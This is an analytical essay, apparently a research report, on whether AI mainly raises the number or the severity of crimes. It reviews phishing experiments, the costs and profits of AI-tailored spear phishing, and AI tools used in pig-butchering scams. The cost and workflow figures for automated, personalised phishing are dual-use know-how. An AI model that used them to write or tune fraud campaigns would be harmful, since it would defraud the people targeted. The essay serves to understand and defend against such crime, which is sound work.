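# Does AI make individual crimes more severe or mainly more numerous?

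## How the harm of crime divides into number and size of incidents

Criminals use artificial intelligence (AI) mostly for work they already did by hand. They use language models, the systems behind chatbots, to write phishing messages, which are deceptive emails or texts meant to obtain a click, a password or a payment. They also use them to write spear phishing messages, which are tailored to one recipient, and to keep up their side of the conversation in long romance or investment scams. With other systems they make deepfakes, which are AI-made audio, images or video that imitate a real person. Deepfakes are useful for business email compromise, a fraud in which someone posing as a manager or supplier gets an organisation to send money. AI agents, which carry out many steps on a computer with little supervision, help intruders break into networks. Developers train their models to refuse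 such requests and filter inputs and outputs, but criminals look for ways around these guardrails.

AI could increase the harm from crime by helping criminals hurt more people or take more from each victim. Official and campaigning bodies tend to assert both at once. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), forecast a rise in the "frequency and intensity" of cyber threats and in the "volume and impact" of intrusions. The Consumer Federation of America wrote in *The Scam Economy* (2026) that newer technology, including AI, is driving up scams "in both severity and number". Neither report separates the two effects. A bank needs to know which it faces, because doubling the number of $500 frauds costs its customers as much as doubling the size of each fraud to $1,000, but the two call for different precautions.

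*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 20% rise from the central figure would add $100 billion, enough to reach the damage thresholds at which some AI companies say they would take further precautions. Those companies mostly have single catastrophes in mind, but a modest rise in ordinary cybercrime could do many times the damage of WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware outbreak, which cost about $10 billion on a high estimate. Lukosiute and colleagues also conclude that the data are too patchy for anyone to see an AI-driven increase in the total directly. Any such increase therefore has to be inferred from evidence about the number and size of incidents.

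### Attempts, success rate and severity

For any kind of crime in a given period:

total loss = attempts × success rate × average loss per incident

An attempt is one approach to one potential victim, whether or not it succeeds. An incident is an attempt that succeeds and causes loss or harm. The success rate is the share of attempts that become incidents. Volume is the number of incidents in the period, which equals the number of attempts times the success rate. Severity is the loss or harm per incident.

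The number and size of incidents are easy to confuse because an increase in either raises total harm. In an invented example, a gang sends a million emails, one recipient in a thousand pays, and each loses $500, which makes 1,000 incidents and $500,000 in losses. If AI improves the emails so that three in a thousand pay, there are 3,000 incidents and losses triple to $1.5 million, but severity is unchanged because the average victim still loses $500.

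Press accounts often call this kind of change an increase in severity. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that scams with links to AI tools tend to "scale more quickly and be more severe, with higher payoffs". That description rested partly on revenue, which also grows when an operation takes the same amount from more people. Phishing experiments measure an even earlier stage of the crime. Most record the click rate, the share of recipients who click the link in a test email, and a click may never lead to a loss.

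The factors can change together. A cloned voice that persuades more employees to make a transfer may also persuade them to make a bigger one, which would raise both success rate and severity. A gang that starts writing to less promising people will raise its attempts and lower its success rate. The formula leaves out one cost, defence spending, to which Lukosiute and colleagues attribute about $100 billion of their $500 billion. Failed attempts can increase that spending without producing any incidents.

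### Why most people never meet a targeted attack

The standard account of how criminals trade the number of incidents against their size predates language models. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asked why so many people neglect basic precautions online and come to no harm. He attributed this to the way an attacker's costs grow.

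In a mass attack, the criminal uses one message or method on many people, and adding another person takes almost no extra money or effort. A targeted attack requires preparation for one victim, which the criminal must repeat for each new one. In both cases, the criminal's takings are N × Y × V, where N is the number of people attacked, Y is the yield (the success rate) and V is the average value extracted from a victim. This is the loss formula without what victims spend on cleaning up.

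Herley's example starts from a documented spam campaign of 350 million emails that brought in $2,800. Assume it just broke even, so that it also cost $2,800. An attacker who spends an hour on each victim, at the minimum wage, can reach 386 people for that money. She is behind by a factor of about 900,000 in reach and has to make it up in yield, in value, or in both. Tailoring does raise yield. Herley cites an experiment in which 16% of people fell for generic phishing emails and 72% for targeted ones, a gain of 4.5 times. With that gain alone, each of her victims would still have to be worth some 200,000 times as much as the spammer's. (Herley concedes that mass attacks in the wild do far worse than 16%; one greeting-card spam campaign infected about four recipients in a million. A skilled attacker could therefore gain more ground on yield than the experiment suggests, though Herley thought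 it hard.)

A targeted attacker therefore has to go after the rich. This works only if wealth is held by few people and is visible from outside, so that she can tell whom to attack. Wealth is concentrated enough, since only 1.8% of Americans have more than the average. But that makes everyone else a poor target, and time spent on them lowers her return. "Most users never see most attacks," Herley told a workshop, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010).

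Herley and a Microsoft colleague, Dinei Florêncio, took the same reasoning further in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). An attack that works on one person can still lose money for anyone who tries to make a living from it. For example, knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

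Herley's later article *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* turns this into a rule that the average gain from an attack must exceed its average cost. Both averages include failed attempts, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into money as well as the attack itself. Finding victims is hard. If one person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and the criminal can afford no more than 20 attempts per success, the criminal needs some outward sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. Few such signs exist, so most people who could be robbed at a profit escape.

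### What changes as the cost per victim falls

Targeted attacks were rare because tailoring each message took labour, which language models can now do cheaply. In *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) gave a model the Wikipedia pages of British Members of Parliament, had it write a biography of each, and generated individual emails for more than 600 of them. Hazell estimated that 1,000 such emails cost $10 and took under two hours to generate. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) gives a cost of $0.002 to $0.004 per email.

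At that price, the $2,800 in Herley's example, which bought 350 million bulk emails or 386 hand-prepared attacks, now buys between 700,000 and 1.4 million tailored emails. The spammer had about 900,000 times the targeted attacker's reach, and now has between 250 and 500 times. If tailoring still multiplies yield by 4.5, the targeted attacker's victims need to be worth roughly 55 to 110 times as much as the spammer's, down from 200,000 times.

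At one success per thousand attempts, an attacker who spends an hour of minimum-wage labour ($7.25) on each attempt must take $7,250 from every victim to break even, while one who pays $0.004 per attempt must take $4. The lower cost makes it profitable to target people with only a few thousand dollars in the bank, who could not have covered the cost of the labour. Hazell drew this conclusion directly from Herley's argument, writing that a lower cost per user makes it economic to aim customised attacks at a wider segment of the population. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) similarly says that the old trade-off between the volume of attacks and their quality is weakening, and *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to break-ins and blackmail.

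Being able to make more attempts also makes victims easier to find. A criminal who can make only 20 attempts per success needs a sign that is 500 times as common among good targets as in the general population. With 2,000 attempts, the sign needs to be only five times as common, so an age bracket or a job title might be enough.

The newly attacked people are therefore poorer, on the whole, than the old targets, because they previously weren't worth the cost of a tailored attack. So if AI only makes tailoring cheaper, the average loss in *tailored* crime should fall.

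Making emails cheaper to write can increase fraud only so far, because somebody must still collect addresses, host a false website, answer the people who reply and get the money out. Herley observed that the classic advance-fee scam begins as a mass mailing and then turns into one-to-one manipulation, which also takes labour, though a language model can do much of it. Getting the money out may be the tightest limit. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves need money mules, people who accept a reversible payment and send it on in a form no one can recall. Each mule can be used only once or twice, so where mules are scarce, a thief with ten times as many stolen passwords does not make ten times as much money. This limit matters less for scams paid in cryptocurrency, because no bank can reverse the transfer.

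The cost of an attack also never reaches zero. If it did, Herley points out, every target would be under attack all the time, and there would be far more spam than there is. When many criminals can automate an attack on the same asset, they flood the market and the asset's value drops. Attacks that pay well while they are new may therefore pay much less once everyone can run them.

### How a changed victim mix moves the average

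The victim mix is the proportion of low-, middle- and high-value victims among all incidents. A shift in the mix can change average severity even when no type of crime has become worse. The following example is invented.

In a hypothetical case, criminals commit 100 targeted crimes a year that cost victims $100,000 each, and 10,000 mass crimes that cost $500 each. AI then makes it worthwhile to target people whose losses would fall between these amounts, so criminals add 5,000 tailored crimes that cost $5,000 each. The number and size of the existing crimes stay the same.

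| | Loss per incident | Incidents before AI | Incidents after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | $100,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Tailored with AI | $5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Mass | $500 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| All incidents | | 10,100 | 15,100 |
| Total loss | | $15 million | $40 million |
| Mean loss | | about $1,485 | about $2,649 |

The mean loss per crime rises by 78%, even though targeted crimes and mass crimes each cost the same as before. The median, the loss of the victim in the middle of the ranking, stays at $500. If an analyst classifies the new crimes as "targeted" because each message was written for its recipient, the average loss from a targeted crime falls from $100,000 to about $6,863. The same events could therefore be reported as a near doubling of severity or as a steep fall, depending on which average is used.

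The overall mean would also have been $2,649 if AI had added no crimes but had raised the loss in each of the 100 targeted cases to about $217,500, which would be a real increase in severity. If AI had instead added 5,000 mass crimes with losses of $500 each, the mean would have fallen to about $1,159, though nobody would have been safer. The mean loss across all crimes is therefore weak evidence on its own, and counts and losses for each type of crime are much better evidence.

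### Why severity is hard to measure

Even within one type of crime, the average loss per incident depends on what counts as an incident. Imagine a scam ring that takes ten payments of $1,000 from each of 50 people. This can be counted as one operation that took $500,000, 50 victims who lost $10,000 each, or 500 payments of $1,000. If AI lets the ring handle 200 such victims, the loss per operation quadruples, but the losses per victim and per payment stay the same.

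Real figures raise the same difficulty. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, found that scam operations with visible links to AI vendors took in $3.2 million on average, against $719,000 for the others. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* noted that the AI-linked operations had about 4.5 times the revenue and about nine times as many transfers per day. It interpreted this as the same operation reaching more people and persuading more of them to pay. On that reading, the gap in revenue is largely due to volume, while DIGIT's reading attributes it to severity.

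*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) groups more than 5,000 insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 into about 150 events, each of which hit at least two organisations. One of the largest was MOVEit, in which criminals stole data from many organisations through a flaw in one file-transfer program. MOVEit is a single huge incident when counted by event, but a surge in the number of incidents when counted by victim, as in the loss formula.

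Losses are also heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large incidents make up much of the total. In the dataset of cryptocurrency thefts behind *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026), fewer than 50 incidents account for about 80% of the losses. Such large losses can pull the average far above the typical loss. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) reports a mean loss of $5,580 and a median of $575 in complaints that a US complaint centre had passed to the police. The paper also shows that a single response can distort a survey. In a sample of 1,000 people scaled up to a population of 200 million, one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate.

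If AI only makes crimes more numerous, the average loss per crime can still rise when the distribution of losses has a heavy enough tail. Statisticians describe a heavy tail by an index α: the chance of a loss larger than x shrinks roughly in proportion to x^(−α), so a small α means that huge losses are relatively common. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. When α is below 1, the theoretical mean is infinite, and the sample average tends to rise as the sample grows because a larger sample is more likely to include an extremely large loss. The typical total of n such losses grows in proportion to n^(1/α), so the typical average grows in proportion to n^(1/α − 1). With α at 0.65, doubling the number of incidents raises the typical average by about 45%, even though every incident comes from the same distribution as before. The average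 can't keep rising indefinitely, because no victim can lose more than it owns. The median loss is much less affected by the number of incidents.

A selection effect is a difference that arises because larger or more skilled criminals adopt AI, not because AI made them larger or more skilled. If rings earning $3 million a year buy a face-swapping tool and rings earning $700,000 do not, AI users will appear to earn more than four times as much as non-users, even if the tool is useless. Researchers can avoid this by assigning AI-written and human-written messages at random, as in phishing experiments. With real criminals, the nearest substitute is to follow the same ring before and after it adopts the tool, but the ring may have bought it because business was already growing.

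### Three positions

One view is that AI mainly increases the number of crimes. Criminals make more attempts, and a larger share may succeed, but victims of each kind of crime lose about as much as before. If this is right, incident counts should rise while the median loss within each type stays roughly flat. Herley's point about competition gives some reason to think the median loss might even fall.

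Others hold that AI increases the loss from each crime. A fraudster who convincingly imitates a chief executive might obtain a larger transfer than one who sends an email, or an extortionist might use a model to read the stolen files and set the ransom at the most the victim can afford. This view is supported if comparable victims of the same crime lose more when the criminal uses AI. A higher average loss across all victims would not be enough to show this.

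The remaining position is that AI lowers the cost of attacking each victim, so tailored attacks spread from the richest targets to people and firms with a moderate amount to steal. Crimes with losses between those of mass frauds and the largest thefts should then become more common, and the average loss from a tailored crime should fall. The average loss across all crimes could rise or fall, depending on whether the new victims lose more or less than the average victim did before.

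## Phishing experiments that compare AI, human and mass emails

Phishing is easier to study than most crimes because researchers can send people harmless imitations and count who clicks the link. If they also assign the emails at random, they avoid the selection effects that distort data on real criminals. Such experiments can show how much each attempt costs and whether AI raises its success rate, at least as measured by clicks.

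### The Braunschweig experiment

The main evidence comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026). Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent test emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, including researchers, administrators, technicians and working students.

The researchers first searched the web for each person's email address. They found public information about 4,010 people and nothing about the other 3,731, who could therefore get only generic emails. They randomly picked 100 of the 4,010 for hand-tailored emails and 600 for generic ones. The remaining 3,310 got AI-tailored emails.

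For the AI-tailored emails, small language models read up to five web pages about each person, wrote a profile, picked a suitable sender from a list of invented senders and composed a message, typically on a university theme such as a conference invitation. For the hand-tailored emails, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing, using the same information and list of senders. The two generic emails were a password-reset notice modelled on the university's earlier staff training and a staff-survey invitation written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

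A week before the first test email, all staff were briefed that a phishing exercise was coming and asked to delete anything suspicious. The university also let the test emails past its spam filter. Bypassing the filter probably made little difference, because when the researchers tested it on 3,949 emails, it flagged only one.

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Clicks per delivered email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
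| Generic, human-written | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI-written | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| AI-tailored | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Hand-tailored | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The click rate per delivered email was 3.9% for all generic emails, 10.4% for AI-tailored emails and 24.2% for hand-tailored emails. The paper's headline rate for AI-tailored emails is 10.0% because it divides clicks by emails sent rather than delivered.

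Using AI to write generic emails brought no gain here, but tailoring them did. A person with seven minutes per email still did more than twice as well as the models. The human result is based on only 24 clicks and one skilled author. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well, is about 17% to 34%. Even the low end is well above the interval for AI-tailored emails, 9.4% to 11.5%.

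### How much the tailoring added

Czybik and colleagues write in their abstract that AI tailoring "almost triples" the click rate, and elsewhere they put the figure at 2.74 times. *AI Goes Phishing*, a web page from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where two of the authors work, gives 2.4 times.

The 2.74 figure is the click rate for all tailored emails (354 of 3,276) divided by the rate for all generic emails (144 of 3,653). The 354 clicks include 24 on hand-tailored emails, so the figure slightly overstates the advantage of AI-tailored emails, which is about 2.6 without those clicks. The 2.4 figure matches the click rate per AI-tailored email sent (10.0%) divided by the rate for the password-reset notice (4.1%). But the paper gives 2.4 as the advantage of hand-tailored emails over AI-tailored ones, so BIFOLD may have picked up the wrong number.

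Both multipliers have a larger problem. Everyone who got a tailored email had some public information online, while most people who got a generic email had none. These two groups behaved differently even when they received the same thing: people with public information clicked on 5.9% of generic emails, and people without it on 3.6%. (The second group may have had more unused accounts, since fewer of its emails arrived at all.)

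The fair comparison is among people about whom public information was available, because the researchers randomly assigned which type of email they received. In that group, 330 of 3,177 people (10.4%) clicked on AI-tailored emails and 32 of 547 (5.9%) clicked on generic ones. The click rate for AI-tailored emails was therefore about 1.8 times as high, with a confidence interval from roughly 1.25 to 2.5. Earlier exercises at the same university suggest a similar gain. Two password-reset emails in 2024 had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, so the rate for AI-tailored emails was between 1.5 and 2 times as high.

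Czybik and colleagues argue that their click rates are a lower bound, because they used weak models on staff who had been trained and warned. That is plausible for the rates, but it may not hold for the multiplier. Staff who had already been through a password-reset exercise may have recognised the generic notice more easily than the tailored conference invitation, which would have made tailoring look more effective than it would be elsewhere.

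### Why people with long profiles clicked least

The AI-tailored emails worked best on people about whom little could be found. Czybik and colleagues divided the recipients into thirds by the length of their AI-written profiles. The click rate was 12.7% for short profiles, 12.1% for medium ones and 6.3% for long ones.

The researchers attribute this to the models handling a few facts better than many. With little material, the models repeated what they had, so the email stayed close to something the recipient would recognise. With more, they paraphrased, left out details and drifted off the subject. To support this explanation, the researchers measured how much wording carried over from the source text to the profile and from the profile to the email. Profiles of people with little online material did stay closer to the source text. But the typical email reused about 17% of the words in a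 long profile and 18% of those in a short or medium one, a difference that seems too small to halve the click rate on its own.

The recipients may also have differed. People with long profiles are presumably more often senior academics, who get many unsolicited conference invitations and may ignore them all. But people with long profiles do not seem to have been more careful in general, since they clicked on 5.5% of generic emails, the same share as people with short profiles. AI tailoring therefore barely raised the click rate for people with long profiles (6.3% against 5.5%) but more than doubled it for people with short ones. These ratios are rough because each generic click rate is based on only ten clicks.

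The kind of personal detail in a phishing email may matter more than the amount. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 US workers to judge AI-written emails that they knew to be simulated. The odds that a worker said they would click rose by 28% with each step up in personalisation. Emails from a named person who mentioned one of the worker's colleagues did better than emails from a department. These are stated intentions, which may differ from what people do with real emails.

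Herley's targeted attacker looks for people whose value is visible from outside, but in Braunschweig AI tailoring helped least against the people with the longest web profiles. Those people aren't necessarily rich, and better models may learn to use long profiles well. Still, the evidence so far fits the view that AI extends tailored attacks to ordinary people more than it improves attacks on prominent ones.

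### A smaller study in which AI matched the experts

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result on human skill. The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and university mailing lists, offered each a $5 gift card or donation, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. The click rate was 12% for a generic control email and 54% for both an email by human experts and AI-tailored emails. When people checked the AI's work and corrected it where necessary, the rate was 56%, but the groups were too small for that difference to be meaningful.

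The click rates were higher because these volunteers had signed up for emails related to what they had told the researchers about themselves, and nobody had warned them about phishing. It is harder to explain why the experts did no better than AI, when in Braunschweig their click rate was 2.3 times AI's.

Chance could account for some of the disagreement between the two studies. With about 25 people per group, the 54% figures for AI and for the experts each have a confidence interval of roughly 35% to 72%, so the experts could actually have done much better than AI. Still, chance alone would produce a disagreement this large only about one time in a hundred.

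A better explanation is that Heiding and colleagues gave the experts a different task. The experts wrote a single email, an invitation to join a research project, which went to all 24 people in their group, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person. The study therefore compares a good template with individual tailoring. The researcher in Braunschweig tailored every email by hand, and an expert who had done the same for these volunteers might well have beaten the AI.

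A formatting mistake may have raised the experts' click rate of 54%. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link extended over the next 25 words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13, though the difference could be due to chance.

The studies also used different models. Heiding and colleagues used two leading commercial models of 2024, GPT-4o for research and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for writing. Czybik and colleagues used open models small enough to run on a single graphics processor, partly to protect staff data and partly because a cautious criminal might avoid online services. In a small side trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles than these open models had. Heiding's volunteers were also easier to research, because each had supplied a university and a field of work. The AI found correct and sufficient information for 88% of them.

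Both studies tested models that are now far behind the best available, so the lead that hand-tailored emails had in Braunschweig may have since shrunk or disappeared.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that AI-written emails succeeded with 11% of 108 older volunteers, about a fifth of the rate among the university volunteers. This doesn't show that older people are five times as safe, because recruitment, warnings and the offer in the email also affect the rate. For the same reason, we can learn much about AI's effect only from comparisons within one study.

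### Earlier tests, 2023 to 2025

In 2023, people still wrote more effective phishing emails than GPT-4 did on its own. For *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) sent 112 volunteers emails built around a Starbucks offer. The click rate was 19–28% for the control email, 30–44% for one written by GPT-4, and 69–79% for one written by people following a set of rules for persuasive deception. Combining GPT-4 with those rules gave 43–81%, a range too wide to rank that email against the others.

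IBM ran a larger test that year on 1,600 employees of a healthcare company. SecurityWeek's *AI Now Outsmarts Humans in Spear Phishing, Analysis Shows* reports click rates of 14% for the human email and 11% for the AI one. According to SecurityWeek, IBM's staff spent 16 hours on their email, while the AI version took five minutes. IBM described the human win as very narrow, and with 800 people per email, the three-point gap could be due to chance.

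The claim that AI has since overtaken people comes largely from Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training. In Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025), the company reported that AI went from being 31% less effective than its human experts in 2023 to 24% more effective in March 2025. It called this a 55% improvement. The click rates behind it are less dramatic:

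| | 2023 | November 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.9% | 2.1% | 2.78% |
| Human experts | 4.2% | 2.3% | 2.25% |

AI did slightly worse at the end than at the start, and it overtook humans because the human rate nearly halved. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) notes this and adds that everyone in the test had been through Hoxhunt's own training. Hoxhunt replies, in effect, that the relative rates matter more than the absolute ones, because it switched from simple prompts in 2023 to AI agents that knew each recipient's role and country. But that change also makes the relative rates hard to compare over time. The improvement from November 2024 to March 2025 is more useful because Hoxhunt used its agent in both rounds. However, Hoxhunt also sells that agent as part of its training.

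Click rates depended more on the recipient's experience than on whether a human or an AI wrote the email. Security Magazine reported that click rates in the 2023 round were more than 14% among less trained users and between 2% and 4% among experienced ones.

### What 1,000 emails cost and bring in

Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath followed their 2023 study with *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (2024), which predicted a sharp rise in both. They estimated that full automation cuts the cost of phishing by more than 95% with no loss of success. In the loss formula, greater quantity means more attempts and better quality means a higher success rate, so both increase the number of incidents. They also say AI increases the "severity" of phishing attacks, but they offer no evidence that each victim loses more.

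The argument about cost is well supported. Czybik and colleagues spent $20 on web searches and estimated the computing cost at about $100, for 50.5 hours on a rented processor at $2 an hour. The total is $120 for 4,010 emails, or three cents each. Their introduction instead gives $150 for the 3,310 people who got AI-tailored emails, or 4.5 cents each. The $120 figure is the better one to use, because they never derive the $150, and at three cents each the total for those 3,310 people would be about $100.

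Suppose a criminal has the addresses of 1,000 people who have some public information online and who click at the Braunschweig rates. Heiding and colleagues estimate that sending costs one cent per email. AI tailoring adds three cents. Hand-tailoring takes seven minutes per email, paid at the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

| | Generic | AI-tailored | Hand-tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 59 | 104 | 242 |
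| Total cost | $10 | $40 | $856 |
| Cost per click | $0.17 | $0.39 | $3.53 |
| Profit if a click brings in $0.82 | $38 | $45 | −$658 |
| Profit if a click brings in $3.20 | $177 | $292 | −$81 |
| Profit if a click brings in $10.74 | $619 | $1,076 | $1,749 |

Generic phishing emails break even when victims lose an average of 17 cents per click, AI-tailored emails at 39 cents and hand-tailored ones at $3.53. These averages include clicks that lead to no loss.

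A method that breaks even may still be less profitable than another. Tailoring emails with AI brings 45 more clicks than generic emails and costs $30 more, so it is the better option once a click is worth about $0.66. Tailoring by hand brings another 139 clicks for another $816, so it is better than AI only once a click is worth about $5.90. The $5.90 threshold depends heavily on wages. It falls to about $1.70 at $2.25 an hour, which Heiding and colleagues use as a global average wage, and rises to about $29 at $34.55 an hour, their figure for the United States.

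AI tailoring is therefore most attractive for victims of moderate value. Mass emails are more profitable when a click is worth only a few cents, and when a click is worth a lot, a criminal with a short list of targets still earns more by writing emails by hand. This assumes that addresses are scarce. A criminal who can always find more people to email gets the cheapest clicks from generic emails, at 17 cents each, and has less reason to tailor them.

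The three values per click in the table also come from Heiding and colleagues. They assume that a successful attack brings in $136 and that 0.6%, 2.35% or 7.9% of clicks lead to one. They had no reliable figures for phishing, so they used percentages from online marketing for the share of visitors who do what the seller wants.

Heiding and colleagues' own calculation is much more favourable to AI, with profits up to 50 times as high in large campaigns. Part of the difference comes from how they count labour. They charge 15 minutes per recipient for the generic email and 30 minutes per recipient for the experts' email, although everyone in each group got the same text. If the experts' half hour is spread over 1,000 people, it costs almost nothing per email, and a template that gets as many clicks as AI-written emails would be just as profitable. Heiding and colleagues warn that a template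 like theirs works only in a uniform group, such as university researchers, and would probably fail with a mixed audience. That is the best argument for tailoring, but their experiment did not test it.

They also include the cost of building the system, which they estimate at $16,120. With cheap labour, an attacker would have to email 2,832 people to recover that at the high conversion rate, 9,878 at the middle rate and 45,860 at the low rate. These figures assume that 54% of recipients click. If only 10.4% click, as in Braunschweig, the middle figure rises to about 66,000, and at the low conversion rate the attacker never recovers the money. Even 66,000 emails is a small mailing by the standards of spam, so automation can still be profitable, but by a much smaller margin.

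Heiding and colleagues use the same $136 for every method, which assumes that AI does not change the loss per victim. The extra profit in their model comes entirely from cheaper attempts and a higher success rate.

### From a click to a loss

Many people who click on a phishing email go no further. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) sent test emails disguised as internal messages to people at a large educational organisation. About 10.1% of recipients clicked on the human-written emails and 12.7% on the AI-written ones, but only 3.6% and 5.1% of recipients entered data, or about 35% to 40% of those who clicked. The AI-written emails did better on both measures, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

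*Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) draws on an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks and presents the case for measuring leaked passwords and reports to the security team as well as clicks. That would bring the tests closer to real incidents, but they still wouldn't measure the money stolen. After getting a password, a thief has to get into the account, find something worth taking and move it out. No experiment can ethically follow a victim that far, so the profit calculations have to borrow their conversion rates from marketing.

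Data on past breaches doesn't show whether cheap tailored emails would make the average attack worse. Czybik and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Barracuda Networks, a security company, in which spear phishing made up 0.1% of phishing emails but accounted for 66% of data breaches. Those figures come from a time when tailoring took labour and criminals saved it for valuable targets, so some of the damage was due to who the targets were. A three-cent email to a junior administrator takes the same form as the older spear phishing, but its target is less valuable.

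Czybik and colleagues also argue that tailoring is dangerous because one compromised account is often enough to get into an organisation's network. But when one account is enough, tailoring adds little against large organisations. If 5.9% of people click on a generic email and decide independently, an attacker who writes to 100 employees already has a 99.8% chance of at least one click. With ten employees, AI tailoring raises the chance from 45% to 67%. Better emails should therefore add the most break-ins at small organisations and in attacks where only one particular person will do. How much an intruder can take afterwards depends on what the network holds and how well it is protected inside, which click rates don't measure.

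## Investment and romance scams that buy AI tools

The costliest romance and investment scams take weeks of conversation before the victim pays anything, whereas a phishing email needs only a click. Language models can write most of that conversation. This could let a gang talk to more people and win more trust from each one, so AI might raise both the number of victims and the amount each one loses.

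### How a long scam works

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked inside scam organisations. Most of the insiders were low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into compounds in Southeast Asia, and 30 were managers, money launderers or other senior staff. They described romance-baiting, better known as pig butchering, in which a scammer befriends or courts someone, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment.

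Workers start by sending "wrong number" texts and social media messages in bulk. They ask anyone who answers about their age, job, family and investments, and drop people who have little money, reply rarely or stay doubtful. For the next few weeks or months, a worker plays an attractive, wealthy friend or partner who gradually brings up a talent for investing. A senior colleague then takes over and leads the victim to a fake trading platform. (One worker had heard that a copy of the platform costs a little over $200.) The victim makes a small deposit, sees invented profits and can often withdraw some money, which makes larger deposits seem safe. When the victim tries to take out more, the scammers invent fees or freeze the account. They continue until the victim has nothing left or stops responding.

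For *Victim as a Service* (2025), Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues observed one of these scams by having a language model pose as a victim, a 53-year-old software engineer. A stranger praised his posts on Truth Social, a social network, and after five days and a dozen messages asked to move to another messaging app. The stranger then sent daily greetings and photos on WhatsApp, followed by a link to a Bitcoin magazine. On day 12 the scammer pushed the supposed victim to install a trading app, although he had claimed to own only about $300 in Bitcoin. The researchers stopped after 28 days without installing it.

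Spokoyny and colleagues estimate that quicker scams, such as fake prizes and technical support calls, generally bring in less than $2,000 per victim. A long scam can bring in tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### Where staff time limits the number of victims

Gressel and colleagues mapped the roughly 300 staff of one scam division in Myanmar. About 260 of them (87%) made first contact and built trust. The other 40 or so handled the financial stage, management, money laundering and technical work. One worker can keep dozens of chats going, but each chat takes weeks and may bring in nothing, so workers screen people early, much as Herley's targeted attacker has to.

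Interviews with scam insiders suggest that generative AI has raised, but not removed, the limit on how many people a network can work on at once. The Next Web goes further, arguing that the limit came from the need for trained staff who spoke the victim's language and that AI removed it. Gressel and colleagues began asking insiders about AI in late 2024, and all 34 they asked said they used ChatGPT every day. They used it to improve the tone of drafts, translate messages into languages such as Arabic and Spanish, and suggest replies based on the chat so far. Fewer than 35% described early trials of more automated work, such as one worker using a model to answer several victims at the same time.

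No insider reported a scam in which AI ran the whole trust-building stage. The main obstacle was that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for automated access to a model. Gressel and colleagues expect that to change as models get cheaper and police raid more compounds. They also expect people to keep control of the financial stage, which gangs entrust only to their most skilled staff.

This division of labour could raise or lower the average loss. If AI reduces the staff time each conversation takes, a gang can spend weeks on people with modest savings, and the average loss falls. But suppose the senior staff can handle only 100 victims a month, and the junior staff currently deliver 200 candidates. If AI lets the junior staff deliver 400, the senior staff can pick the richest quarter instead of the richest half. The average loss then rises because the victims are richer, even though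 nobody has become easier to persuade.

### Operations that paid AI vendors

The largest body of data on real scams comes from Chainalysis, the cryptocurrency-tracing company. Anyone can see payments on a public blockchain, but not who owns the addresses. Chainalysis combines the payment records with other open sources to work out which addresses belong to scams and which to their suppliers.

In an analysis from January 2026, which Asia Times republished, Chainalysis picked out scams with on-chain links to Chinese AI vendors. These vendors, many of them on the messaging service Telegram, sell face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models. DL News reported that one vendor charged $200 for "face-changing services". Chainalysis then compared these scams with those that had no visible link to an AI vendor:

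| | Linked to AI vendors | No visible link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Mean transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Dividing daily revenue by daily transfers gives about $138 per transfer for the AI-linked scams and $133 for the others, a difference of less than 4%. On these figures, the AI-linked scams earn more per day almost entirely because they receive more payments.

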